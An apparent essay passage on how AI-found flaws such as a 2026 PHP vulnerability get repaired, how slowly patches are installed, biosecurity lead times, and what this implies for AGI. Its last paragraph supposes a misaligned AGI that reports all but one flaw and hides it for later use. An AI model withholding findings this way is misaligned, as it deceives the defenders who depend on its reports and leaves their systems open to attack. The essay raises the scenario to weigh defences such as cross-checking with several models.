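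Luck also helped. Modern servers shuffle where they keep things in memory, which made the flaws hard to exploit reliably. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks this partly explains the lack of successful attacks and expects attackers to improve. The firm VulnCheck has already built an attack that works on several versions of PHP with this protection switched on. A security researcher at Vanderbilt University, writing in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, attributes the outcome to "luck, not a system" and calls the episode close to a best case.

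The dates support him. Wiz found the flaws independently and reported them 13 days after Calif did, using commercial models that many other people could use. Attackers could have done the same during the 71 days that the repair took, so keeping such a flaw secret for more than two months is risky.

Installing the repair was the weakest part of the defence. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73 percent of PHP installations were on versions the developers no longer supported. Those versions got no official repair, although some suppliers adapted the new repair for older versions. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for the company to act. Even administrators who had updated could not always tell whether they were safe, because the version number a server reported was often unreliable. The Korea Times' *Rush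 to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide* (2026) cites experts who expected patching to take weeks, months or longer.

In the autumn of 2026, defenders found and repaired a dangerous flaw in time, but did not protect most of the machines that had it. These events made Nathan Lambert nervous about his earlier view that the spread of such models had changed little.

They also show that the lag between closed and open models delays only those attackers who have to find a flaw for themselves. Once the details leak or the fix is public, attackers can start from those, and a capable open model can now help them. The secrecy around PHP ended after ten weeks, well before a six-month lag would have ended.

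### Six months for fast and slow systems

Suppose defenders get a model that finds flaws six months before attackers have an equally good one, and that a fixed share of the remaining machines installs the repair in each period. If half of them update every $h$ months, the share still unprotected after $t$ months is

$$u(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The table compares a system where half the remaining machines update each month with one where half update each year. In the first row, the repair is ready at once and attackers can't make use of it for the full six months. In the second row, writing the repair takes 71 days, as with PHP. In the last row, attackers can use the repair against people one day after its release.

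| Time to install before attacks begin | Unprotected if half update each month | Unprotected if half update each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 percent | 71 percent |
| 3.7 months | 8 percent | 81 percent |
| 1 day | 98 percent | 99.8 percent |

Protecting 99 percent of machines takes 6.6 months in the monthly system and 6.6 years in the yearly one. Browsers, phones and well-run company laptops update at least as fast as the monthly system, so a six-month lag is long enough to protect nearly all of them if attackers have to wait that long. Industrial control systems and medical devices are closer to the yearly system, because their owners can often change them only during planned maintenance or have to wait for the manufacturer. Most of these machines would still be open to attack after six months.

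The last row shows why a head start in finding flaws is not enough. In April 2026 few attackers could have turned a new repair into an attack within a day, so Glasswing's partners could publish repairs and still have some time before attacks began. Since GLM-5.3, a developer who publishes a repair has to assume that someone will attack within a day. The fast system then does hardly better than the slow one, and owners need another way to protect a machine until they install the repair, such as disconnecting it. That is possible for a website but may not be for a water treatment plant.

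Real updates follow a less smooth curve. Careful owners update first, so the rate usually falls over time, and some machines never update. An old PHP server that nobody maintains would be as vulnerable after a five-year window as after a six-month one.

### Biology takes longer

A company can copy a software patch to a million machines almost for free, but somebody has to make and ship every dose of a vaccine and persuade a person to take it.

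In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use biological weapons. No developer had said this about a model before. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, Adler (2025), who used to lead tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, expected other developers to have similar models within months and warned that one of them might publish the weights. If open models were three to ten months behind, as most estimates suggest, a comparable open model would have appeared between August 2025 and March 2026.

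Vaccines could hardly have been ready by then. The fastest to be developed were those for Covid-19. Scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and the United Kingdom approved the first vaccine to have passed a full-scale trial on 2 December, almost 11 months later. Getting people to take an effective vaccine was even slower, which is why the end of China's zero-Covid policy two years later was so deadly.

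Work on an ordinary vaccine also can't begin until someone has identified the disease, so the time before an attack is most useful for measures that work against many diseases, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling masks.

These take time for other reasons. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in rich countries ran short of masks and gowns because factories could not meet a worldwide surge in demand, although manufacturers knew how to make them. DNA screening needs rules that suppliers and buyers will follow. In April 2024, the White House published a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and gave them a year to comply. In May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a presidential order told officials to revise or replace the framework.

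Attackers are slower in biology too. They have to get materials, grow something dangerous and spread it, and they can't quickly try again if they fail. Adler allows that materials may be a bigger obstacle than people think, and that few people want to do this kind of harm, but he doesn't find it comforting to assume that Anthropic's warning was mistaken. Slower attacks may give defenders extra months, but they can't count on them. A disease that spreads by itself has no equivalent of a quick software fix, and the closest thing to taking a website offline is a lockdown.

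### What carries over to an AGI

An AGI would find and repair software flaws even faster, but the gain would be limited unless it also sped up installation. In the PHP case, Calif took 12 days to find the flaw and the Foundation took 71 to repair it. If an AGI did both in one day, the time until about 98 percent of machines were safe would fall from 266 days to 184 in the monthly system, and from 6.2 years to 6.0 in the yearly one.

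AI might also help install repairs, for example by testing each one against a hospital's old equipment or by finding forgotten servers. Some of the work would still need a person with physical access to the building and an owner willing to let an AI change the system.

Defenders could do better by removing the causes of whole groups of flaws instead of fixing each flaw separately. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Mozilla has evidence that removing a cause can work. Some years ago it changed Firefox's design to block one type of escape from the browser's defences, and it found in its records that AI models tried this route many times in 2026 and failed. This protection doesn't require the defender to know about every flaw, so it could work better against an attacker smarter than the defender. But rewriting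 old software takes a long time, and the new version has to reach the same machines that are slow to get updates.

We can learn much less from the events of 2026 about an AGI that has harmful aims of its own. Mozilla and the PHP Foundation depended on models to report the flaws they found. A misaligned AGI could report almost everything and keep one flaw for later. If Mythos Preview had done this, Mozilla would have counted 270 flaws instead of 271 and had no reason for suspicion. Searching the same code with models from several developers would reduce the risk, much as Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon alongside GPT-5.6 Sol to find the PHP flaws. That works only if at least one of the models can find the hidden flaw and is honest enough to report it.
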